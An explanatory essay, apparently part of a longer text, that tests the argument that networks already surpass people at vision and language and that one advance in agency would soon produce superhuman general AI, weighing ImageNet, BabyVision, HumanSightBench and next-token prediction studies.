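# Superhuman vision and language in neural networks, and whether a breakthrough in agency would quickly produce superhuman general AI

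## The claim, its four steps and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring the error, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Since the early 2010s, these networks have become the standard tool for recognising images and processing written language. In the 2020s, companies have also used them to build agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web or writing and running code.

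Some forecasters conclude from this history that the last stretch to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work) could be short, with little warning. They argue that neural networks already beat people at vision and language but lack agency, the ability to form a plan of many steps towards a goal, carry it out and correct it along the way. They think one new method could supply that ability within years, and because the new system would start with all the old skills, it would be better than people at nearly everything almost from its first day.

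### The four steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. Networks already surpass people at vision and language.
2. Agency is the main thing they lack.
3. One algorithmic advance could supply it within years.
4. The resulting system would keep the existing skills and so be generally superhuman almost at once.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent (0.8 to the fourth power).

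Some of the steps could also be true while others are false. If networks still do worse than people on odd or cluttered photographs, agency could still be the biggest gap and one method could close it, but the resulting network would plan well and see poorly. Step 2 could also be false even if step 1 is true and somebody finds a method for planning. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists hierarchical planning as one of six missing abilities, along with continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If that list is right, step 2 is wrong, because a network with planning added would still fall short on the other five.

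Step 3 fails if agency arrives through hundreds of small improvements, or if the single advance exists but takes forty years to find. Networks would still be as good at vision and language, and as short of agency, as the argument supposes, but nothing would happen suddenly. Step 4 could fail because training a network on a new task can damage its performance on old ones, or because a skill that shows up in one-step tests may fail in the middle of a long plan.

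### The machinery

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across an image. For a black-and-white image, a filter might be a three-by-three grid of nine weights. The program slides the filter over the image and, at each position, multiplies each pixel by the weight over it and records the sum of the nine products. High sums mark the places where the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. Later layers apply filters to the resulting maps of sums, combining edges into textures and textures into parts of objects. A final layer gives each possible label a score.

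A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. To write text, the program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that processes each token by drawing on other tokens in the text, with learned weightings. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input, so one system can now be relevant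 to both halves of step 1.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. The network produces an action, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. It seems like the natural way to train for agency, since nobody has to write out the correct plan in advance. But a reward at the end of a thousand actions carries very little information about which of them led to it.

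A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, or harness, which is ordinary code that gives the model memory, tools and repeated turns. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the scaffold as every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the standing instructions, the code that runs tools when the model calls them, and the code that extracts a final answer. In a typical loop, the scaffold gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next action, runs that action, saves the result, and prompts it again.

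The last term, algorithmic advance, means a new method of building or training a network, rather than more computing power or more data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives rough yearly growth rates for hardware, spending and algorithms. Better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". However, the factor of 3 measures savings in reaching a level of performance that networks have already reached, while step 3 concerns a method that gives networks an ability they did not have.

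### What "superhuman" leaves open

"Superhuman" means better than people on a stated measure, so its meaning depends on which people, which task and which score are chosen. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes four readings of "people": a superhuman system might outdo the average person, the average expert, every individual human, or the combined ability of humanity.

Whether a chess player counts as good depends on the comparison. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, is any good at chess. He is good compared with other people, but not compared with the best programs. Similarly, if a program beats every club player but loses to Carlsen, the same program is superhuman when measured against club players but not when measured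 against him.

The choice of task determines whether a capability is narrow (skill at one defined task or family of tasks) or general. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is superhuman at Go and useless at everything else. The choice of score is easier to overlook. Employers can learn something about a person from an exam mark because, in people, exam marks correlate with other abilities. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out, in discussing OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, that a network can be superhuman at an exam even when its mark doesn't predict those other abilities.

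Because of problems like these, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that claims of superhuman language understanding had no sound basis at the time, but that nobody had shown humans to be better either. Models have changed a lot since then. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues took it as given that current systems are "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)", and inferred that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start.

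That inference is close to step 4, but "generally superhuman" can mean far more. The DeepMind report defines AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence as one that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A new agent could beat the median person at nearly everything and still be far from superintelligence, so a defender of step 4 has to say which definition the agent would meet.

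Forecasts of AGI have the same problem. Goldfeder and colleagues collect definitions that range from matching "a well-educated adult" to OpenAI's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and they find no consensus in industry or academia. A predicted date for AGI therefore means little unless we know which definition the forecaster used.

### What agency is, and what it is not

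*The Agency Overhang*, by the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish (2023), is the standard statement of the gap between what a model can do in one short step and what it can plan and carry out over many. Ladish calls this gap the agency overhang. He defines agency as "the ability to generate and carry out complex plans to do specific things", such as running a software company or a research programme on cancer treatments. A system is more agentic when it can carry out more complex plans with more steps.

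A simple calculation shows why the two can differ so much. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task, the model completes 37 per cent of tasks with a hundred steps and about 4 in 100,000 tasks with a thousand. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, its success rate at a hundred steps rises to about 61 per cent, even though it is no better at any single step. This is why the definition should include correction. A large gap on long tasks could therefore come mostly from differences in reliability, with planning playing a small part.

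Other researchers define an agent differently. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, found no widely accepted definition, so it used a loose set of properties, including the ability to reach a goal without being told precisely how. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines an agent functionally, as a system that generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat generates actions by switching the heating on and off, but it has no model of outcomes beyond what its designer built in.

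The distinction that matters most for step 2 is the one between agency and intelligence. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that the usual tests of agents mix the two, because they measure reasoning, choice of tools and the share of tasks completed all at once. They propose to treat agency as a separate property with three dimensions: how firmly a system holds its preferences across tasks, how far it can proceed without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its early attempts fail. (They offer these as a starting point, without having tested them.)

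This is a different notion from Ladish's. A stubborn, independent and rather stupid program would score high under Boddy and Joseph's notion but low under Ladish's, which also counts the complexity of the plan. Complex plans surely take intelligence as well. The four-step argument depends on Ladish's notion, since only a system that carries out complex plans well would be dangerous or useful in the way that forecasters have in mind. But the objection about mixed measurements still applies. When an agent gives up halfway through a long programming task, its completion rate alone doesn't show whether it lost track of what it was doing or couldn't write that part of the program. According to step 2, agents mostly fail because they lose track.

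None of this involves consciousness or free will. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) counts systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions *as if* they had beliefs and goals, which leaves open whether they have any. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) holds that AI systems have no agency in a meaningful sense, because people set their purposes and their apparent choices come from design decisions, including built-in randomness. That is a serious point about who is responsible for what a system does, but it doesn't affect the four steps, because a program that could run a software company on its owner's orders would have all the agency the steps require.

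### Where the claim comes from

An early, related argument appeared in October 2021 on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place. lsusr (2021), in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, considered what might be holding superintelligence back, dismissed data, hardware and the difficulty of writing the software, and concluded that the obstacle was theory, in the form of one or more missing technical insights. lsusr suspected, on "just gut instinct", that the core learning algorithm of the human brain would fit into a handful of scientific papers, and gave better than even odds that a start-up could run it on ordinary hardware. This argument already contains step 3, but the missing insight concerns how mammalian brains work, and the post does not discuss agency.

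Ladish contributed the part of the argument about agency in April 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, when hobbyists were building scaffolds such as AutoGPT around the model. He wrote about language models, not vision, and his claims were more cautious than those in the four-step argument. He said it was hard to estimate how quickly planning could develop and wrote of "some risk" that it would be fast. He thought any of several advances might close the gap: further scaling, new training methods or architectures, or better scaffolds. In his view, the danger was much the same whichever it was.

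His description of the models is now out of date. In 2023 he wrote that they had little ability to carry out complex plans, and that he knew of nobody who had trained a model specifically to work better inside a scaffold. By 2026, *SIA* had described a system that updates both its scaffold and the model's weights, and Genewein and colleagues had cited the use of AI to translate a 500,000-line code base into another programming language in under two weeks.

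The best-known number comes from the same spring, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed in a short TED talk that something smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". bayesed (2023) shared a recording on LessWrong on 7 May, in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky called the number a wild guess, and MediaPost reported that he was invited to speak only days before the talk. His estimate includes neither a date nor any mention of agency. Its lower end, zero, would mean that no further breakthrough of that size is needed.

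Eli Tyre later gave step 4 its slogan when he wrote that a first AGI built by adding a missing ingredient to current methods would be "born superhuman". He meant superhuman in breadth of knowledge, working memory and speed, rather than in vision and language. Steven Byrnes has since argued at length for a sudden jump of this kind. There are also milder and vaguer versions. *Real AGI*, another forum post, predicts that several added capacities, each relatively easy to build, will together produce AGI. Scientific American has presented the idea to general readers with "flexible reasoning" in place of agency, while noting that some researchers expect the missing piece to take longer.

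### Which evidence bears on which step

Contests between people and machines are evidence about step 1 if we know who the people were and what counted as a win. Tests of agents in games, measurements of how long a task they can complete, and observations of agents in real jobs all show how large the gap in agency is and how fast it is closing. This evidence cannot establish on its own that agency is the main thing missing. That requires ability profiles, which score the same system on many separate abilities and so can reveal other weaknesses.

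The history of earlier algorithmic advances is the best guide to step 3, because it shows how often a single method has added a new ability and how long the method took to spread. It also helps with step 4 in cases where researchers checked whether the old skills survived. Theoretical arguments address both steps but don't settle either, because nobody has yet described the method they concern. Forecasts and expert surveys are relevant mainly to the words "within years", and they are the weakest evidence because they record what people believe about the date.

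## Contests between people and machines at recognising images

People who say that networks already see better than humans usually have one contest in mind. In 2015 a Microsoft system named the contents of photographs with an error rate of 4.94 per cent, when the best human score measured on the same task had been 5.1 per cent. That result is still the main support for the vision half of step 1, so it matters what the task involved and who the person was.

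### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that crowd workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 researchers ran a yearly contest on part of it, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million photographs for training. The entrants' programs labelled 100,000 test photographs whose official labels the organisers withheld. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the official label.

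*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, lists the winning error rates: 28.2 per cent in 2010, 16.4 in 2012 (achieved by the convolutional network AlexNet), 6.7 in 2014 and 2.25 in 2017. The organisers then retired the task because there was little room left for improvement.

The human figure comes from Russakovsky, Karpathy and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They found the task extremely hard for untrained people, who often overlooked the right category because they didn't know it was on the list. So they built a web page that showed each test photograph beside a searchable list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and trained two people to use it. The first person practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1 per cent wrong. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0 per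 cent wrong. The two averaged about an image a minute, though some breeds of dog, bird or monkey took several minutes. GoogLeNet, the network that won in 2014, did worse than the first person on the same 1,500 images, getting 6.8 per cent wrong.

A few months later, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reached 4.94 per cent. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) they called this, to their knowledge, the first published case of a program surpassing humans on the challenge. (The textbook gives the credit to ResNet, which won the 2015 contest with 3.57 per cent, but the 4.94 result is the earlier one.)

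| Contestant | Top-5 error | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Second person, 100 practice images | 12.0% | 258 test images |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 winner | 6.7% | full test set |
| Best single network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* | 5.71% | 50,000 validation images |
| First person, 500 practice images | 5.1% | 1,500 test images |
| Six networks combined, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* | 4.94% | full test set |
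| ResNet, 2015 winner | 3.57% | full test set |
| Either of the two people correct | 2.4% | 204 test images |
| SENet, 2017 winner | 2.25% | full test set |

The "human level" here is one person's score. An error rate of 5.1 per cent on 1,500 images is about 76 mistakes, few enough that the person's true rate could be anywhere from roughly 4 to 6 per cent, so a lead of 0.16 points means very little. The 4.94 per cent error rate also came from six networks combined, and the best single network had a higher error rate than that person.

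People improve when they combine their answers too. The two annotators both labelled 204 of the images, and at least one of them was right on all but five, or 2.4 per cent. That is lower than ResNet's error, though five images is a small number and this way of counting generously assumes that somebody always knows which annotator to believe. By 2017 the winning network had less than half the error of the first person, so machines did overtake a trained individual on this task and with this scoring, but they had not done so convincingly in February 2015.

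### What the contest rewarded

The 1,000 ImageNet categories are an odd selection, and more than 120 of them are kinds of dog. A person can see at once that a komondor is a large dog with a mop-like coat, but gets no credit unless one of their five guesses is "komondor".

Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the first person's mistakes by cause. In 28 cases the person failed to tell apart closely related species or breeds, and in another 18 the person hadn't realised that the right category was on the list. Both kinds of mistake reflect a lack of knowledge rather than poor eyesight in the ordinary sense. Avoiding all 46 would have cut the person's error rate from 5.1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

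GoogLeNet made only 7 mistakes of the first kind. Its troubles were different:

- It failed on 22 images because the object was small or thin, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in somebody's hand. The person made no mistakes of this kind, apparently because people use the surroundings to work out what a tiny object must be.
- Thirteen of the images it got wrong had a photo filter that changed the contrast or colours. One of the person's mistakes involved a filtered image, and Russakovsky and colleagues didn't think the filter was to blame.
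- It failed on 6 images that showed the object as a sketch, statue, toy or shadow. Again the person made no such mistakes.

The network's advantage was a large memory for fine categories, such as dog breeds, while the person was better at recognising objects that were tiny, recoloured or drawn. Their average scores over 1,000 categories therefore depend on how many of those categories are dog breeds.

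The system built by Kaiming He and colleagues made no errors in 113 categories, but it missed 49 per cent of letter openers and 38 per cent of spotlights. They likewise wrote that machines still made obvious errors in cases that are trivial for humans, and that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. People who later cited the result have tended to omit this caveat about general object recognition.

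### Errors in the answer key

The contest also assumed that each photograph has one correct label. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found three problems with this assumption. Many photographs show several equally prominent objects, but the official label names only one. Other labels are wrong because the crowd workers were asked only whether a proposed label fitted and never saw the alternatives. For example, a feather boa is labelled "quill" and a school bus is labelled "passenger car". Some categories are also duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

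To fix this, they collected label suggestions from a set of networks for the 50,000 validation images, the public set that researchers use to compare models. They kept the official label where all the networks agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each suggestion, and the new key accepts any label that their combined answers supported.

Much of the recent progress shrank when networks were scored on the new labels. Among the weaker half of the networks tested, a gain of one point on the old labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the stronger half, it went with a gain of only 0.51 points. Part of the explanation is that networks had learned the labellers' habits. Photographs of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a program that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official one about 30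 per cent of the time. The best networks matched it 71 per cent of the time, which better recognition of the objects can't explain. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) also traced biases that networks exploit to how ImageNet's makers collected the labels.

How far this disadvantages people is less obvious. A network trained on 1.2 million official labels can reproduce the labellers' habits better than a person who has studied 500. But five guesses are enough to name the monitor and the keyboard as well as the computer, and in 2014 crowded photographs caused 24 of GoogLeNet's mistakes and 12 of the person's.

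*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough correction of the labels so far. Seven trained annotators, with suggestions from several models, relabelled the validation images from scratch and drew a box around every object that stands out at first viewing. By their count, about 12 per cent of the official labels are wrong, a third of the images should have more than one label, and 3.8 per cent contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated that 0.3 per cent of labels were wrong, based on the 1,500 test images that their first annotator saw. With labels this unreliable, a difference of a percentage point or less between two contestants is almost no evidence of which one recognises images better.

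On their corrected labels, the best specialist network, EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's own categories, named a valid object with its top guess 91.4 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose multimodal model that can also write essays and run tools, did so 77.6 per cent of the time. The specialists' advantage comes partly from having trained on the official labels. On single-object photographs where the official label was wrong, GPT-5.4 was right 46 per cent of the time and EVA-02 36 per cent. GPT-5.4 was still well behind on the whole set, and general-purpose models are the kind that companies turn into agents.

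Label errors can also make networks look worse than they are. Researchers who want a harder test often keep only the images that existing networks get wrong. Guo (2026) examined this kind of filter in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. Under the official labels, all 66 of the ImageNet-trained networks in his main comparison got the same 1,892 of the 50,000 validation images wrong. Judged against the corrected labels, the official label was wrong for 61 per cent of these images, compared with 11.1 per cent of the whole set.

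Mislabelled images are more likely to survive the filter because a network that recognises the school bus will never call it a "passenger car", even when that is its label. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of all images that survive the filter, and c the share of mislabelled images that survive it, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is πc/f. Guo's figures imply that about 21 per cent of the mislabelled images survived, but fewer than 2 per cent of the correctly labelled ones, a ratio of about twelve to one.

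Another 26 per cent of the surviving images had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. The filter was meant to find correctly labelled photographs of a single object that none of the 66 networks classified correctly. Only 11 per cent of the survivors fit that description, about 200 images, or 0.4 per cent of the original set. The same problem affects some published tests. By the corrected labels, 32 per cent of the ImageNet pictures in the ImageNet-Hard benchmark have no correct answer in the key. But in ImageNet-A, where people picked out clear single-object pictures after the filtering, Guo found about 10 per cent of labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

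### New photographs of the same categories

A network that has learned to recognise teapots should recognise them in photographs not previously used for testing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every network they tested did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The networks' ranking hardly changed, since gains on the old test went with larger gains on the new one.

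A drop like this could simply mean that the new photographs are harder. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested this by giving both sets to people in a year-long experiment. They trained five people on the task, and the group first labelled 40,000 images from the two test sets with every category that applied, so that a contestant would get credit for naming any of the objects in an image. Then the five took the test.

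Their accuracy was the same on the old photographs and the new ones, while all the networks did worse on the new ones. Only the latest networks, from 2020, were on a par with the best of the five people. On the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things, people were still 4 points ahead of the best network on the original photographs and 10 points ahead on the new ones. (The paper's own text says 11.)

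This is the best comparison of people and networks on ImageNet so far. It used more people and better labels than earlier comparisons, and it allowed several valid answers. On this test, networks matched a good human labeller around 2020, five years later than the famous headline claimed, and only because of their results on animals and plants.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that much of the networks' drop in accuracy on the replacement set comes from the scoring. A network loses points when it names a valid object other than the labelled one, so it loses more on the new set if more of the new photographs show several objects. They tested 315 networks with a different rule. For a photograph with three valid labels, the rule counts how many of the network's three highest-scoring guesses are valid.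 This made the gap between the old and new sets much smaller. They also pasted two to nine cut-out objects onto black backgrounds and found that networks trained with one label per picture could still recognise several objects without scenery to help them.

I think this reply is about half right, to judge from the human experiment.

When Shankar and colleagues accepted every valid label, the networks still scored lower on the new photographs than on the old ones, while the people did not. Shankar and colleagues also estimated that 30.0 per cent of the old photographs and 34.4 per cent of the new ones have several valid labels. Under one-label scoring, that difference could lower a network's score by at most 4.4 points, which is too little to explain the whole drop. One-label scoring therefore exaggerated the networks' weakness on new photographs, but some of the weakness is real.

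Progress on this task has since slowed. On the labels corrected by Volkov and colleagues, EVA-02 scores less than one point higher than EfficientNet-L2, a network from 2020. This may be because disputed labels leave little room for improvement. But such a small gain is no reason to think that networks have closed the gap with people on everyday objects.

### Puzzles for small children

Besides naming the main object in a photograph, people can follow a line through a tangle, count things, judge which way a face is turned and imagine a shape from behind. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested multimodal models on skills like these, which children develop early and with little help from language. They took about 100 example puzzles from children's textbooks and developmental tests, searched the web for similar pictures, and had two experts check every question. The finished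 test has 388 questions of 22 types.

Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, took the whole test and averaged 94.1 per cent. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7 per cent over three runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2. The gap was widest on puzzles where the answer depends on exact shape or position. When asked to count the blocks in a stack, some of them hidden, the adults were always right and the best model was right 20.5 per cent of the time. On mazes, Gemini scored 30 per cent and the adults scored 95.

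Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the models did worse than the three-year-olds. Gemini did better than them but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. People repeat this finding, but it is the weakest part of the study and much less firm than the comparison with adults, because the gap is only about four questions and all the children came from one school population.

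Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn the picture into words and then reason about the words. A description such as "the line curves left, then down" no longer identifies the line once it crosses another. If so, a model that answers by drawing should do better. They adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which could trace a path or circle an object. The best of the three generators scored 18.3 per cent, and none solved a maze. This result doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because the generators were different models and were scored by a different method.

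### HumanSightBench

The models tested in *BabyVision* are now several releases old. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 2,876 questions about counting, reading, colours, charts, mirror images and other everyday matters. Each question had to be clear, have one answer that the picture alone could justify, and be impossible to answer from its text alone. Three people also had to answer it correctly, working independently. Su and colleagues then removed the questions that models had already mastered.

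Their measure is pass@3, which counts a question as solved if the model gets it right at least once in three tries. This usually gives a higher score than averaging the tries. If a model's chance of success on every try were p, its pass@3 would be 1 − (1 − p)³, so a model that is right 30 per cent of the time would score about 66 per cent. GPT-6 Astra had the best score of the eight models, 65.6 per cent. Its average accuracy on a single try could be anywhere from 22 per cent, if it got each solved question right just once, to 65.6 per cent, if it got them right every time.

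The scores vary a great deal between skills:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising grids | 54.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Following lines | 28.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| Reading text content | 16.8% | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% | 65.6% |

Some of the failures appear to be visual. One picture shows a panda hidden in zigzag stripes, and GPT-6 Astra answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once. In another, a speech bubble contains the letters "cirto", which the model read as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", all three times. The shape of the bubble seems to have biased the model towards that word.

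Errors in counting are harder to interpret. One question asks how many rings have the same colour as a marked one. The answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121. A person gets this right by going through the rings one at a time and remembering which ones are done, which takes patience as well as eyesight. A model that fails may identify each ring correctly but fail to track which ones it has counted. The error would then be a small example of the problem described in step 2, even though it occurs in a test of vision. Su and colleagues accept that their test can't distinguish errors of perception from errors of reasoning or misunderstandings of the question.

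The test also doesn't measure how well models see overall, because of how Su and colleagues chose the questions. Suppose people can easily answer 10,000 questions about pictures and a model gets 9,000 of them right. If the testers remove 7,000 that every model has mastered, the same model will score 2,000 out of 3,000, or 67 per cent, on the rest. Questions that people find hard, such as the breed of a dog, are never included, so no model could show an advantage there. A score of 65.6 per cent is therefore compatible with very good vision that has some gaps, which the test is good at finding.

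Guo's finding about filters also applies here. If any wrong answers got past the three human checkers, they would have survived the removal of easy questions more often than right ones. They would be most common among the 461 questions that no model had solved in an earlier round of testing. But all three checkers had to agree on each answer, which should have kept the number of wrong ones small, and a few wrong answers could hardly explain a counting score of 27.5 per cent.

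*BabyVision* is less open to these objections because its selection process had no step that removed questions for being easy for models. However, it covers a narrower range of tasks. Reading an X-ray or finding a button on a screen doesn't require solving mazes, so a model could be poor at mazes and still be useful for those tasks.

### The vision half of step 1

As of late 2026, the first half of step 1 is false as a claim about vision in general. Adults easily answer many simple questions about pictures that the best models get wrong, even with three tries. Su and colleagues selected against questions that were unclear or required expertise, so neither problem can explain the models' failures on HumanSightBench.

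Specialist networks categorise photographed objects about as well as a trained person who has studied the list of categories, and they are better at telling apart breeds and species. Their advantage over untrained people is larger, and general-purpose models now outperform untrained people too. Volkov and colleagues found that a language model alone labels ImageNet pictures better than crowd workers do, though a trained person working with a model does better than either. If this is superhuman vision, it is superhuman only at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

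The narrow claim supports the rest of the argument less than it might seem to. Under step 4, a new agent would keep the skills that networks already have. But the best ImageNet scores belong to specialist models such as EVA-02, and an agent built on a multimodal model would start with that model's visual abilities and weaknesses, including its trouble with counting and with reading what is actually written.

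A defender of the argument can answer that the gaps in machine vision are closing. GPT-6 Astra scored 28 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same questions and three times as high at following lines. Some of that difference may come from how the questions were selected, since any older model used to filter out easy questions would score worse on those that remained. Even so, the change is large, and the vision half of step 1 could become true without any advance in agency. An agent may also not need superhuman vision, since it could write a short program to count the rings, or zoom in and look again, much as the human checkers were allowed to do. That would be enough for a useful agent, and perhaps a dangerous one, but it is a weaker starting point than step 1 asserts.

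## Contests between people and machines at language

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports the contest that bears most directly on the language half of step 1. People were given the same task that language models train on, which is to guess the next token of a text. They did worse than the models, including small models that write worse than people do.

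### Guessing the next token

Sixty people took part in the first of two experiments. They were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. Each participant used a website to work through a random passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web page text. They guessed the next token, saw the right answer and then guessed the one after it.

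The players got 29 per cent of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

Tokens are awkward for people because many are fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that are whole words, 62 per cent of the total, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell whether the fragments had confused people or the filter had removed rare names, which models handle better.

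A model's best guess is also only part of its prediction, because the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The usual score for these probabilities is perplexity, which is based on the logarithmic penalty used in training, and lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty for each token is in bits, and perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average penalty. If three correct tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the penalties would be 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average would be 2 bits, and the perplexity would be 2² = 4. A model that always had to choose among four equally likely tokens would get the same score.

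Nobody can write down a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so in the second experiment Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity by asking people to compare two tokens at a time. Each of 54 people read up to 120 tokens of a web page and then saw two candidates for the next one. One was the real next token, and the other came from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights. The person then chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1 to 99 per cent, that the first candidate was the real one.

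An answer of 80 per cent means the player thinks one token is four times as likely as the other. Such ratios are enough to recover a probability, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. Suppose only three tokens were possible, and a player thought the right one was twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. Relative to the right token, the likelihoods would be 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 1.75, so the player would be giving the right token a probability of 1/1.75, or 57 per cent.

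Doing this for the whole vocabulary would take 50,000 questions per passage, so the experimenters asked only about tokens that GPT-2 small had generated. Most of these are tokens that were likely to appear, and the calculation has to correct for that. If r is the player's probability for a sampled token divided by their probability for the right one, and g is the probability with which GPT-2 small generates the sampled token, then the player's probability for the right token is about 1 divided by the average of r/g.

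A player who thought GPT-2's tokens were indistinguishable from real ones could also have maximised their score by answering 50 per cent every time, which would have revealed nothing about their own predictions. To prevent this, the experimenters weighted the points so that players did best by giving their honest ratio, but some players found the scoring hard to understand.

Human perplexity was higher than GPT-2 small's. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, since it rests on 1,640 answers about only 120 passages and the calculation assumes that all the players shared one set of probabilities. Overconfident answers also raise the figure sharply because the scoring is logarithmic, so a player who gives the real token a probability of 1 per cent incurs a penalty of at least 6.6 bits. Shlegeris and colleagues think the figure is high partly because people are bad at stating probabilities,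 rather than at predicting text.

### Why winning at prediction proves little about language

Language models have large advantages over people at predicting the next word. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) estimate that an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also retain facts from their training text. Anyone who knows Elvis Presley's birthplace can predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers never knew it or have forgotten. A model can also access every earlier word of a long Russian novel, while a human reader loses track of the minor characters.

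The models' lead has grown since 2022. Oh and Linzen report that better models used to predict people's reading speeds more accurately, because people slow down at words they don't expect. This reversed from around 2022, because newer models predict the text far better than human readers do.

The contest is unfair, but that doesn't weaken step 1, which is about what networks can do. A stored fact is useful to an agent however the network learned it.

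The choice of task is a bigger problem. As Shlegeris and colleagues point out, people write more coherent text than GPT-2 does, and yet GPT-2 predicts better. A writer needs only one good continuation. A predictor needs the odds on all of them, including the odds that this particular author would write "big" rather than "large". If a model can win this contest while writing worse than its opponents, then winning can't show that a model is better at language. (It does show that models trained on human text need not level off near human ability, at least on their own training task.)

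### A plan that ordinary training fails to teach

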